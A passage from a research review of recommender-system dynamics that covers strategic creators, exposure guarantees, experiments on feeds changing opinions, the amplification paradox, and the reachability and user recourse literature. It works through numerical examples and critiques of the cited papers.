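Whether many clusters are better than two depends on what one is worried about. In *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026) also find that a smaller k produces more clusters, but they consider this harmful.

In one model, each user has social contacts and an anchor that pulls on the user's opinion. The opinion also moves toward a weighted average of the user's own view, the contacts' views and the recommended creator's stance. Creators have anchors too, and they move toward the average opinion of their audience.

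An ordinary recommender in this model looks for creators close to the user's opinion, while the socially aware one looks for creators close to the average opinion of the user and everyone who can influence the user through at most d links. Suppose a user at 0.8 follows three people at 0.4, 0 and −0.4, and the creators are at −0.8, 0 and 0.8. The ordinary recommender picks the creator at 0.8. With d = 1, the average is 0.2, so the socially aware one picks the creator at 0.

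Schüepp and colleagues simulated 600 users with about 11 contacts each, 50 creators and two topics. They measured clustering by comparing each user's average distance to their own cluster with their average distance to the nearest other cluster. If these distances are 0.1 and 0.5, the score is (0.5 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.8. They measured satisfaction by how close users' opinions were to the content recommended to them. Clustering and satisfaction both fell as d rose, but at d = 3 clustering had dropped sharply while satisfaction was still high. They also compared d = 3 with the ordinary recommender in a simulation that used a real network of 4,039 Facebook users and invented opinions.

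This evidence comes from simulation. The paper's theorem covers only users who stay with the same creator forever. It proves that their opinions settle and that stronger social influence reduces the recommender's influence. The second result is almost an assumption, because the weights on the user, the contacts and the creator must add up to 1. The theorem doesn't establish the paper's broader claim that clustering provably rises with the influence of recommendations.

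I also doubt that the benefit depends on social ties as such. The people within three links of a user can make up a large part of a network this size, so the recommender may reduce clustering by steering everyone toward the middle. Averaging over the same number of random users would be a good test of this. However, the simulations suggest that the ties themselves help, since raising the number of contacts from 11 to 21 reduced clustering even under the ordinary recommender.

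### Creators who choose strategically

Creators in both models follow a fixed adjustment rule and respond only to the people they have just reached. A strategic creator would also consider what rivals are making and the people who currently watch someone else. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no creator can gain by changing only their own choice.

*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth et al., 2022) studies "exposure games", in which creators freely choose their content to get as much exposure as they can. It proves that whether equilibria exist, and what they look like, can depend on seemingly minor choices, such as whether the recommender's vectors may contain negative numbers.

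For example, two creators compete for three users at 0°, 120° and 240°, and each user sees the closer creator. Wherever one creator settles, the other can find a position that wins two of the three users. They can't both have two, so one always has a reason to move, and no equilibrium exists in which each creator sticks to one kind of content. If the vectors have no negative entries, all directions lie between 0° and 90°. With users at 0°, 45° and 90°, both creators can choose 45° and share the audience, and neither gains by moving.

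Hron and colleagues also find that the diversity of strategic content depends strongly on exploration. We can see one reason by taking a softmax policy with a very small β. Creator i's share of a user's recommendations is then approximately

(1/n) × (1 + β(p·qᵢ − average affinity of all creators))

Summed over users, this is largest when qᵢ points in the direction of the average preference vector, so every creator has the same best choice. A policy meant to spread attention widely therefore rewards them all for making the same thing. Creators in Lin and colleagues' model also converge under such a policy, but they do so because their content keeps being shown to the same users.

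In *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2023) ask when creators specialize. They consider equilibria in which all creators draw their content at random from the same distribution, and say that specialization occurs if that distribution includes more than one direction, where each direction is a genre.

Whether creators specialize can depend on how quickly production costs rise with quality. Suppose that a longer item vector means better content, and that a vector of length ℓ costs ℓᶜ to produce. One user likes only comedy, (1, 0), and another only drama, (0, 1). A single mainstream piece, (1, 1), gives each user a score of 1 and costs 2^(c/2). Two specialized pieces, (1, 0) and (0, 1), achieve the same scores for a total cost of 2, which is cheaper when c is above 2. More generally, for two equally common tastes at an angle θ, creators start to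 specialize once c exceeds 2/(1 − cos θ). This threshold rises to 4 at 60°, so creators have less reason to specialize when their audiences have similar tastes.

Specialization also affects income. If everyone competes in one genre, creators keep improving quality until the cost uses up the revenue. With several genres, they compete less directly, and Jagadeesan and colleagues show that creators can make a profit even at equilibrium.

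User tastes are fixed in both games, so they can't be used to test what would happen if users moved toward the genre they were shown. Specialization might then sort users into as many groups as there are genres.

### Creators who leave

A creator can also respond to a small audience by giving up. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a popularity loop in which early engagement earns a creator more recommendations, which bring more engagement. Newcomers struggle to gain an audience, and the benefit of early engagement helps explain why some people pay click farms to fake it.

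They illustrate the consequences with three creators, each of whom probably leaves if their share of recommendations is below 10%. The table gives the value of each creator's content to three groups of users:

| Users | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (100 people) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Group 2 (100 people) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Group 3 (10 people) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the recommender shows everyone their favorite, creator 2 reaches only the third group, which is 4.8% of users, and has about a 0.5% chance of staying. Once creator 2 leaves, the third group's best remaining option is worth 0.2 instead of 0.9.

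This example assumes that tastes are fixed. If they instead changed under the spherical rule, the third group would come to rate creator 1 highly, and a platform that looked only at ratings might conclude that it had never needed creator 2.

One remedy is to guarantee every creator a minimum share of exposure. With a 12% minimum, creators 2 and 3 each have an 88% chance of staying, even though hardly anyone wants creator 3's content. This guarantee reduces the total immediate value to users by at least 16%, and three quarters of that loss comes from showing people creator 3. The alternative is to guarantee exposure in proportion to how much users value the content. Giving creator 2 the same 12% this way reduces total immediate value by only about 4%, because creator 3 is guaranteed less than one view. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that the first guarantee may still be better if creator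 3 is the only source of some viewpoint.

A platform doesn't have to meet such a target at every moment. It can keep a running total for each creator and raise the scores of those who have fallen behind:

adjusted score = value to the user + gain × max(0, target so far − exposure so far)

Suppose that creator 2 should get 70 views in a week but has only 19 after three days, when the target for that point is 30. With a gain of 0.05, the boost is 0.55, which raises creator 2's score for the second group from 0.4 to 0.95, just above creator 1's 0.9. The recommender shows creator 2 to this group until the shortfall falls to 10 views. If many members of the third group happen to visit that day, creator 2 catches up without displacing anyone's favorite. Choosing the target is harder, because the right target depends on how users and creators will change over months.

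### When content costs almost nothing

All these models have a limited set of creators, each of whom makes one kind of content or pays to make something better. Generative AI weakens both limits, since anyone can now post any amount of content at little cost. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models creators who can make a piece by hand in their own style at a cost, generate one for free, or make nothing. The generated piece is a random draw from what the AI model tends to produce.

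Suppose 80% of users and creators prefer mainstream content and 20% prefer a niche, but the AI model produces mainstream content 95% of the time. In Chaimanowong's model, a piece earns more when there are more interested users per piece of content. If earnings follow the square root of that ratio, the platform takes no commission and handmade work costs 0.5, then all mainstream creators switch to AI. More than three quarters of niche creators also switch, which makes niche content scarce enough for the rest to profit from continuing to work by hand. The niche ends up with 9% of the content, although 20% of users prefer it.

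Total engagement falls by only about 1%, but niche users engage 32% less and mainstream users 6% more, so a platform that tracked only the total could easily miss the change. Chaimanowong shows that sharing part of the platform's revenue with some creators can increase high-value handmade work and raise the platform's profit, without having to detect AI content.

User tastes don't change in this model either, but its result matters for models in which they do. Under top-k truncation, a cluster can last only if it has at least k creators. If a niche is down to three creators and k is 5, two of the five creators its users can see come from outside the niche, and the users' tastes start to drift. When content is easy to produce, it is also easy to keep the item pool growing, which Jiang and colleagues found necessary to stop interests from degenerating. But near-copies of a user's favorite item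 probably don't provide the novelty their remedy requires.

AI search systems change the creator's role further by writing an answer and citing a few sources. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models publishers who rewrite their documents to get cited, with a penalty that grows as they move further from the original text. The answer is partly an average of the retrieved documents, so when publishers make their documents more like the answer, they also change the answer.

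If the document closest to the answer gets all the credit, some of these games have no equilibrium in which publishers settle on a text, because rivals can keep taking the credit from each other by getting slightly closer. In simulations, publishers usually did settle when a softmax rule divided the credit, but Dekel and colleagues could guarantee this only for a narrow family of linear rules. Some stable rules left users and publishers considerably worse off overall than unstable ones.

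## What experiments and platform data show about taste change

All models in which users adapt assume that what people see changes what they like. To confirm this, researchers would have to show that people's tastes changed, that exposure caused the change, and that it lasted. They would also have to rule out that the recommender merely showed different content or learned more about existing tastes.

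A clean test would randomly assign people to different feeds for several months, then give everyone the same items to choose from. If the groups still chose differently weeks later, their tastes would have changed. Existing experiments include parts of this design.

### Ratings that follow the displayed rating

Many sites show a predicted rating next to an item. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that this number affects how users rate the item after consuming it. Users gave higher ratings when researchers artificially raised the prediction and lower ratings when they lowered it. Adomavicius and colleagues call this preference pollution.

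The effect is causal, because the researchers chose the predicted rating shown to users, but it is only an effect on the stated rating of a single item. Someone who gives a film four stars instead of three because the site predicted five may not want to watch more films like it.

Preference pollution can distort the ratings a recommender learns from even if the user's taste stays the same. Suppose a user thinks a film deserves 3 stars, but the site displays a prediction of 4, which shifts the user's rating 30% of the way toward it. The user then gives 3.3 stars. The system measures an error of 0.7 stars instead of 1, so it looks more accurate than it is and corrects its estimate by 30% less.

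### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a YouTube-like site with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, participants started with an assigned video and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four. In the slanted condition, three of the videos on each list shared the political leaning of the video just watched and one opposed it. The balanced condition offered two of each. The four experiments had 8,883 participants in total, and sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

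The slanted lists changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. They raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points for conservatives. On an opinion index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the only significant effects of slant were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who started with a conservative video, both in the same experiment.

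The difference in exposure was also small, since 12 percentage points over four choices is about half a video per person. In the earlier opinion model, each video moves the viewer a fraction α of the way toward its stance. If every video were at one end of the scale or the other, replacing half a liberal video with half a conservative one would shift the index by about 0.04 at α = 0.1 and by 0.005 at α = 0.01. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so they are evidence against a large α, but they could not have reliably detected an α of 0.01. At that value, 200 one-sided videos would still move a viewer 87% of the way to the extreme.

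The assigned first video had a clearer effect. Among moderates with slanted lists, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. This fits update rules in which people move toward what they see, although Liu and colleagues measured the effect immediately after viewing.

In the fourth experiment, 1,032 people watched fixed sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. The increase had no detectable effect on their opinions. The site in these experiments did not use viewing histories to tailor its recommendations, so the experiments test how people respond to slanted content but not the full closed loop.

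### Switching a political feed on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studied a working platform for longer. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. They assigned the feeds at random, and the treatment lasted seven weeks on average. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off:

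| Share of users who | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Put Republican policy priorities first | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follow any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

(The first row is an average score, because users could share some of the priorities.) All the effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off are. The comparison for switching off had three times as many users, so low statistical power doesn't explain the difference.

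Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help explain it. The algorithm showed more conservative content, and people who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. If these users had returned to the chronological feed, their feeds would still have contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who never switched. Longtime users of the algorithm probably already followed such accounts, and kept following them when they switched it off.

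Most of the models have no memory like the list of followed accounts, which can make a change in opinion last even if the opinion would fade without continued exposure. The experiment can't show whether the change lasted on its own or because of the newly followed accounts, since it never removed those accounts and then measured opinions again. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not observe.

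The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents. Conservative posts also made up more of the political content Democrats saw, 9.3% instead of 5.4%, but their views hardly changed. Under the spherical rule, people move away from content they disagree with as strongly as they move toward content they agree with, so Democrats should have become more liberal. The sample is too small for a firm conclusion about each party, but the result fits the experiments on corrections and the death penalty, which also found little sign of repulsion.

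Neither switch changed party identification or affective polarization, which is hostility toward the other party. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election also found no political effect from turning the algorithm off. Stronger interventions have had effects. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarized, and another in which researchers changed affective polarization by moving hostile political posts up or down in X's feed.

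### A temporary campaign that retrained the recommender

A lasting change in viewing can also come from what the recommender has learned. In spring 2022, a large Chinese short-video platform ran a week-long campaign of videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyzes 100,000 users from a randomly chosen treatment group and 100,000 from the control group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the videos' scores for treated users until one had appeared in their feed. About 18% of the treatment group saw a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

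Late-night use in the treatment group rose by 14.75% during the campaign and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had been showing some people too little celebrity content, so it had little data on their interest in it and no reason to change its policy. The reminders produced new data, and the system then recommended more of this kind of entertainment. The same problem occurs in the news-feed model, where a recommender that doesn't explore can permanently stop showing a stance after one unlucky click.

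To separate the system's behavior from the users', they split viewing into two factors:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos played

After the campaign, the recommender favored categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign. Users also played a larger share of what they were shown, but this increase occurred in nearly all categories and had no clear relation to celebrity content. If the reminders had given people a new taste for celebrities, this share should have risen most in categories related to celebrity content.

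The results from Luo and colleagues are good evidence that the system changed its recommendations, but weaker evidence about why. The share of games in the feed rose by 3.9% in the following eight weeks, while celebrity entertainment, the category the system had supposedly learned about, rose by only 0.6%. Late-night feeds may contain more games, so people who stay up later may simply see more of them. The celebrity share rose most for users with moderate earlier exposure, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

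They acknowledge that they can't fully rule out that the users themselves changed, for example by becoming more attached to the platform. The size of the effect is also a reason for caution, since their estimates imply that seeing a reminder nearly doubled late-night use among the people who saw one because of the campaign. The platform could have tested how much of the lasting effect came from the recommender by resetting its estimates for some treated users to their pre-campaign values after the campaign.

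### Better recommendations on Netflix

Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of upgrading a recommendation algorithm in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*. For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix kept some subscribers on a frozen version of its algorithm while others received every improvement as engineers released it. The experiment included 8,559,252 subscribers.

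The improved system shifted recommendations and viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles, mainly to titles between the 50th and 95th percentiles of popularity. The least popular half gained almost nothing. Concentration, measured by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (the sum of the squared shares of all titles), fell by 5.7% for recommendations but by only 1.2% for plays. Total viewing time rose by 0.37%.

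Viewing can become less concentrated without any change in tastes. Suppose that 60 of 100 viewers always prefer a hit series, 40 always prefer a lesser-known drama, and everyone watches what the recommender shows them. A recommender that identifies only 20 of the drama fans shows the hit to the other 80 viewers. If an improved version identifies 30, the split changes from 80–20 to 70–30, and the concentration index falls from 0.68 to 0.58.

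Aridor and colleagues explain their results with a model of this kind, in which tastes are fixed and the system gets better at finding each viewer's favorite. Their measures of viewing and thumbs ratings don't show whether tastes also changed. To test that, Netflix would have to give both groups the same recommendations after the 60 days and check whether they still chose differently. The Facebook test of demoting borderline videos also lacked this step.

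The result counts against the idea that more accurate personalization must concentrate consumption on hits. But both groups had personalized recommendations, so the experiment can't show how personalization compares with no personalization. The researchers also didn't measure whether individual viewers became more alike.

### The amplification paradox

Audits of recommenders often use automated accounts that click on whatever the system suggests. Several such audits of YouTube found the accounts reached increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content. Yet records of real browsing show that people mostly reach extreme videos in other ways, such as links from other websites. Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) ask in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* why an algorithm that favors extreme content doesn't drive people's consumption of it.

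The simulation has 600 users, ordered from left to right, and 600 items on five topics from far left to far right. Each item has a fixed utility for each user, and the most extreme topics have high utility for only a few users. The recommender finds the ten users whose histories are most similar to the user's and suggests 20 items based on what those ten consumed.

When simulated users picked recommendations at random, as the automated accounts do, they saw more and more extreme items wherever they started. For those who started with a far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps, a modest rise given that such items made up 12.5% of the catalogue.

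The result changed when users chose items in proportion to their utility. Suppose that 3 of 20 recommended items are far-right and have utility 0.01 for a centrist, while the other 17 have utility 1. A centrist choosing at random would pick a far-right item 15% of the time, but one choosing by utility would do so about 0.2% of the time (0.03/17.03). The user's history then contains almost no far-right items, so the system recommends few more of them.

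Ribeiro and colleagues count a topic as amplified if people consume more of it than they would by choosing from the whole catalogue according to utility. In their simulation, the recommender never amplified extreme topics for users who followed their preferences. They used a single set of parameters and compare the model to an "existence proof", meaning it shows one way both findings can be true.

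The explanation depends on centrists' utility for far-right videos staying low. Under the mere-exposure rule, centrists who kept seeing these videos would gradually come to like them, and utility-based choice would protect them less and less. Under the spherical rule, they would come to dislike the videos more. Automated accounts have no tastes, so an audit that uses them can't show which of these happens.

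The finding from the audits is disputed. Liu and colleagues found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate recommendations in their YouTube data. In *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024), Manoel Ribeiro says of a later study he co-wrote that people who followed YouTube's recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do.

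### Which predictions have support

| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| People move toward what they see | Supported for some political opinions, over minutes to weeks |
| People move away from what they dislike | Little sign of it |
| A starting view pulls people back when exposure stops | Untested on X, where the followed accounts remained |
| A taste keeps strengthening until behavior is extreme | Untested, because no platform experiment here tracked liking over many exposures |
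| A recommender's feedback loop drives people into opposed camps | No change in affective polarization on X in seven weeks |
| More accurate personalization concentrates viewing on hits | Contradicted on Netflix |

The evidence that people's preferences move toward the content they see comes from politics, where exposure can change opinions through arguments and new facts. Laboratory studies of mere exposure support a similar effect for images and products, but a platform experiment on tastes in music or film would test this more directly.

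Short studies also have trouble telling the models apart. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), the X researchers say they can rarely observe people for more than a couple of weeks. Suppose that a user's opinion starts at 0.5 and a feed pulls it 1% of the way toward 1 each day. A second user sees the same feed but has an anchor at 0.5 that pulls back equally hard:

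| Time | No anchor | Anchor at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 7 weeks | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 1 year | 0.99 | 0.75 |

After two weeks, the two users are almost indistinguishable, though one is heading for the extreme and the other will stop halfway there.

A longer experiment could still miss population-wide effects. Treated and control users share creators and often the same recommendation model. If creators respond to the treated users, or the model is trained on their behavior, the control group's feed changes too and the measured difference shrinks. To test the predictions about creators and homogenization, a platform would have to randomize whole communities that have little contact with each other and give creators time to change what they make.

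## Reachability: what users can get a recommender to show them

The models so far need an update rule for the user, and the experiments don't settle which rule is right. Dean, Rich and Recht (2019) avoid this problem in *Recommendations and User Agency* by asking what a recommender would show people if they rated things differently, whether or not they are likely to do so.

An item is reachable for a user if some allowed change to the user's ratings makes the system recommend it. The interface determines which changes are allowed. For example, it may let users edit old ratings, or only rate what the system shows next. Dean and colleagues define a user's recourse as the share of unseen items that the user can reach, and the catalogue's availability as the share of items that at least one possible user can reach.

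### Items that can never rank first

Suppose a recommender based on matrix factorization always shows the item with the highest affinity, and the catalogue has four items, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0.4, 0.4). For a user whose estimated preference vector is (x, y), the scores are x, y, 0 and 0.4x + 0.4y. The last score is a weighted average of the other three, with weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the fourth item never scores higher than all the others, whatever the user likes.

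On a plot, the fourth item lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them, and Dean and colleagues prove that the available items are exactly the corners of the hull of all item vectors. The item at (0, 0) matters here. Without it, a user at (−1, −1) would give the fourth item −0.8 and the other two −1. (The paper's main text lets the weights in the average add up to less than 1, which would wrongly rule out the fourth item in this case too. The proof uses weights that add up to exactly 1.)

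An item inside the hull can still rank first if its baseline rating is high enough. If the fourth item's baseline is 0.3 higher than the others', it ranks first for a user at (0, 0). The exact condition is that an inside item is unavailable if its baseline is no higher than the same weighted average of the other items' baselines. Showing a longer list can also make an inside item available. A user at (1, 0.5) gives the four items ratings of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.6, so a system that shows two items would include the fourth.

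### How much one user can change

A user may be unable to reach some available items. Suppose someone has rated a pure comedy, (1, 0), at 1, and can now change only their rating a of a pure drama, (0, 1). If the system refits the user's vector by least squares without a penalty, the new estimate is (1, a). Another comedy with the same vector then scores 1 and another drama scores a, so the drama ranks first only if a is above 1, which is impossible if the rating scale ends at 1. A film at (−1, 0) scores −1 for any value of a, so it always ranks below the comedy.

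In general, the estimate after a change is

new vector = v₀ + Ba

where v₀ comes from the ratings that the user can't change, a lists the ones they can, and the matrix B depends on the items they rated. One changeable rating moves the estimate along a line, and two can move it across a plane. In a model with d features, a user needs d changeable ratings, on items whose vectors point in independent directions, to move the estimate anywhere. Every available item is then reachable, provided that ratings can take any value. A model with 512 features therefore needs 512 such ratings for this guarantee.

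Dean and colleagues also measure how difficult it is to reach an item, by how far the user's ratings have to move from those on file, or from the predicted ratings for items the user hasn't rated yet. Under some conditions, the average difficulty is at most the average distance from the user's estimate to the reachable items, multiplied by a factor that depends on B. With a penalty of λ = 1, this factor is 2 if the two changeable ratings belong to items at right angles and about 8.2 if the items are only 10° apart. The factor is larger for similar items because rating them gives the user little control over the direction that separates them.

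### The first audits

Checking availability exactly takes a lot of computation for long lists, so Dean and colleagues test each item only on a user whose vector equals the item's own. Any item that passes is available, but the test can miss available items. For example, an item at (1, 0.5) fails because it scores 1.25 for that user while an item at (2, 0) scores 2, yet it would outscore the other item for a user at (0, 1).

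The audit covered models trained on 10 million MovieLens ratings of 10,681 films. With 16 features, only about 60% of films passed, even with an allowance for users who had already seen up to 100 films. With 256 or 512 features, about 99% passed even for the shortest lists. The 60% is only a lower bound on the model's availability, though the paper describes it as the availability itself. The films that failed tended to have fewer ratings and lower average ratings, but some unpopular films passed and some popular ones failed. On Last.fm listening data, the small models did even worse.

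In the audit of 100 individual users, models with many features gave the most recourse to users who could edit a long history, while small models gave more to users with short histories or with only five new items to rate. Users could also reach slightly more films by rating five random films than by rating the system's top five, probably because top recommendations resemble one another, so rating them moves the estimate of the user's preferences in fewer directions. This result is a reason to show some random items even if they provide no information about the user.

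### Reachability as a probability

Many policies choose partly at random, so Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, replace the yes-or-no question with a probability. The maximum stochastic reachability ρ* of an item is the highest probability of being shown that item that a user can achieve through allowed ratings. Two further measures compare this with ρ₀, the probability if the user does nothing strategic:

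lift = ρ* / ρ₀

rank gain = old position in the ranking − new position

For a softmax policy, maximizing the probability of item i is the same as minimizing

log(sum over items of e^(βsⱼ)) − βsᵢ

where sⱼ is the score of item j. In matrix factorization and several other models, each score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the ratings the user can change. The expression is then convex, which means that any local minimum is also the global one, and standard software can find it.

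We can solve the four-item example by hand. Suppose the user wants the item at (0.4, 0.4) and can move the estimate anywhere. The problem treats the two features alike, so the best estimate has the form (x, x). Writing t = βx, the probability is

1 / (1 + 2e^(0.2t) + e^(−0.8t))

This probability is largest, at 25.8%, when e^t = 2. If the user starts at (1, 0) and β = 2, the initial probability is 19.2%, so the lift is 1.35, but the item drops from second to third place, a rank gain of −1, because the second item overtakes it. At β = 10, the maximum is still 25.8% but the initial probability is only 0.25%, so the lift is about 104. A high lift may therefore reflect only a very low initial probability.

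The example also contradicts the paper's proposition that, as β grows, ρ* tends to 1 for items the user can bring to the top and to 0 for all others. Here ρ* stays at 25.8% because the user can make all the scores nearly equal. The proposition holds if the target outscores every other item by some margin under the best ratings, or falls short of the top score by at least a fixed margin under all ratings.

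### Popularity at baseline and at best

Curmei and colleagues audited recommendation models for MovieLens films, Last.fm artists and subcategories of Microsoft News articles. With matrix factorization, the calculation for one user and one film took about 0.9 seconds. At that speed, running the calculation for all 22 million user-film pairs one after another would take more than 200 days, so they sampled 176 users and 500 films for each user.

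Less random policies gave a few films a high maximum probability of being recommended, above 5%, while more random ones gave more films a better chance than a uniform draw would. When users could rate only the items ranked next, a nearest-neighbor recommender gave them very little control because those items were close to one another, while matrix factorization gave them more.

The researchers then averaged each item's probability over users and compared it with the item's average rating. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that better-rated items always have a higher probability, for users who can rate the next ten items at β = 2:

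| Data and model | Without strategic ratings | With the best possible ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Films, matrix factorization | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Films, nearest neighbors | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| News, matrix factorization | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Music, matrix factorization | 0.67 | 0.15 |

(The paper's text gives 0.87 and 0.57 for the first row.) In the appendix, the correlation largely disappears when users can edit random items from their history. This contradicts Curmei and colleagues' conclusion that the nearest-neighbor system favors popular films regardless of what users do. The interface therefore partly caused the bias, which a platform could reduce by inviting people to rate old items again.

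### Whether reachability costs accuracy

Curmei and colleagues also prove that a matrix factorization model can make every item reachable without changing any of its current predictions. They add one number to each vector. User vectors get a 0, and each item vector gets the number that makes it as long as the longest item vector. In the four-item example, the longest vector has length 1, so the fourth item becomes (0.4, 0.4, 0.82) and the third (0, 0, 1), while the other two get a 0. All items now lie on a sphere, so each is a corner of the hull. A user who could move the estimate to (0.4, 0.4, 0.82) would give the fourth item a score of 1, the third 0.82 and the others 0.4.

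The theorem requires at least d + 1 changeable ratings with sufficiently varied vectors, and ratings that can be arbitrarily high or low. It guarantees unchanged predictions only until the user rates something else. A high rating for the fourth item would raise the user's third number, which would raise the score of the item at (0, 0, 1), even though no data connect the two items. The result shows that accuracy on past ratings doesn't rule out reachability, but it doesn't show that the system stays accurate when people use their new control over recommendations.

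### Several rounds and other people's ratings

These audits cover a single round and treat everyone else's behavior as fixed. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) relax both restrictions in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*. They define future reachability as the highest probability of getting an item after k rounds in which the user chooses the ratings and the system chooses what to show. Past reachability is based on what the user would be seeing now if they had rated the same past items differently. If someone's feed is all cat videos but would be varied if they had rated those videos badly, the narrow feed reflects their choices and isn't evidence that they lack control.

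They also define instability, the largest change in one user's recommendations that another user can cause by changing their own ratings. For matrix factorization with user vectors held fixed, the most disruptive ratings are always at the ends of the scale, so an auditor needs to check only those. An auditor who can't see inside the system can estimate the effect of small changes by querying it repeatedly. In the reachability experiments, however, the ratings found this way were less effective than those found with direct access.

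On MovieLens data, allowing five rounds instead of one made more items reachable but also gave other users more influence. In most pairs of users, one user could change the other's recommendations either hardly at all or almost completely (an instability near 0 or near 1). Reachability was higher and stability was lower with matrix factorization than with a recurrent neural network.

The paper's introduction says that randomness improves stability and harms reachability, while its conclusion says the opposite. In the experiments, less randomness went with both higher lift and greater stability. At β = 0.8, most lifts were only slightly above 1, whereas at β = 5 many were around 1,000. As in the four-item example, low starting probabilities may explain much of that difference. The trend in stability must reverse at some point, because at β = 0 everyone gets uniformly random items and users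 can't affect one another's recommendations.

### Asking in words

Ratings are an awkward way to ask for something. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let users type a request such as "Movies with inclement weather" and add it to the usual score:

score = usual score + w × predicted satisfaction with the item, given the request

Having a language model judge every item for every request would be too slow, so the researchers collected 220,000 such judgments about films and trained a two-tower model to imitate them. For each new request, the system computes only one vector and compares it with stored item vectors. In practice, they combined each item's ranks on the two scores instead of the scores themselves, because this worked better.

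The request score is an inner product, so an item whose vector lies inside the hull of the other items' vectors still cannot get the highest request score, however the user words the request.

To test reachability, Carroll and colleagues tried to turn one MovieLens user's recommendations into another's. The best genre and decade filters they found closed much of the gap. Requests written by a language model that could see the target list cut the remaining gap by 30% when the two users were similar and by up to about 45% when they were dissimilar. These figures measure what requests can achieve when their author knows the target list.

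The researchers also ran a study with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, who spent eight minutes with filters alone and eight with filters and requests:

| Measure | Filters only | With requests |
|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences (1 to 7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Recommended films already seen | 15% | 5% |
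| Recommended films marked as interesting | 14% | 16% |

All the differences except the last are statistically significant. Carroll and colleagues say that the method didn't reduce engagement, but a study this small could easily miss a modest loss. They also set w so high that the recommendations depended almost entirely on requests, so the study is weak evidence of how the method would work on a platform that gives requests a small weight. Nobody measured whether people would keep writing requests after the first few minutes.

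### Steering a system from outside

*Can We Steer the Black-Box?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents *CtrlBench-Rec*, a test that uses language-model agents that see only a recommender's output. The agents try to find items from a target category, shift their recommendations toward chosen interests, and get away from popular items. The researchers start with 100 agents, group those that behave alike, and merge each group's experience into a new agent, leaving 26.

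With all five recommenders tested on MovieLens, the 26 merged agents found more target items in 20 rounds than 26 random agents did. Zhou and colleagues also claim that the merged agents outperform the original 100, but in their own comparison 100 random agents found more with every recommender. With one called BGE, for example, the 100 random agents found 43% of the targets and the merged agents found 27%. The merged agents did use fewer agents for each item found.

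Rare content was hard to find. After 20 rounds, the agents had found 6.8% of the films in Film-Noir, a genre with 44 films, and 19.6% of war films. They found only 6.4% of the films in Romance, although that genre has 471. The authors suggest that romance films are too varied to form a clear target. Agents with a strong established interest could reverse it, though the recommendations changed little until about the ninth round.

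When Zhou and colleagues extended the test to 200 rounds, the share of targets discovered leveled off at about 55%. This figure shows only what these agents found, although Zhou and colleagues call it a strict upper bound on what anyone could find. To prove that an item is unreachable, an auditor needs an argument that covers every possible behavior, like the convex hull argument.

### Acting together

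Users who can't get a recommender to show them an item on their own may be able to with other users' help. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 platform users, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. The paper examines when such campaigns work.

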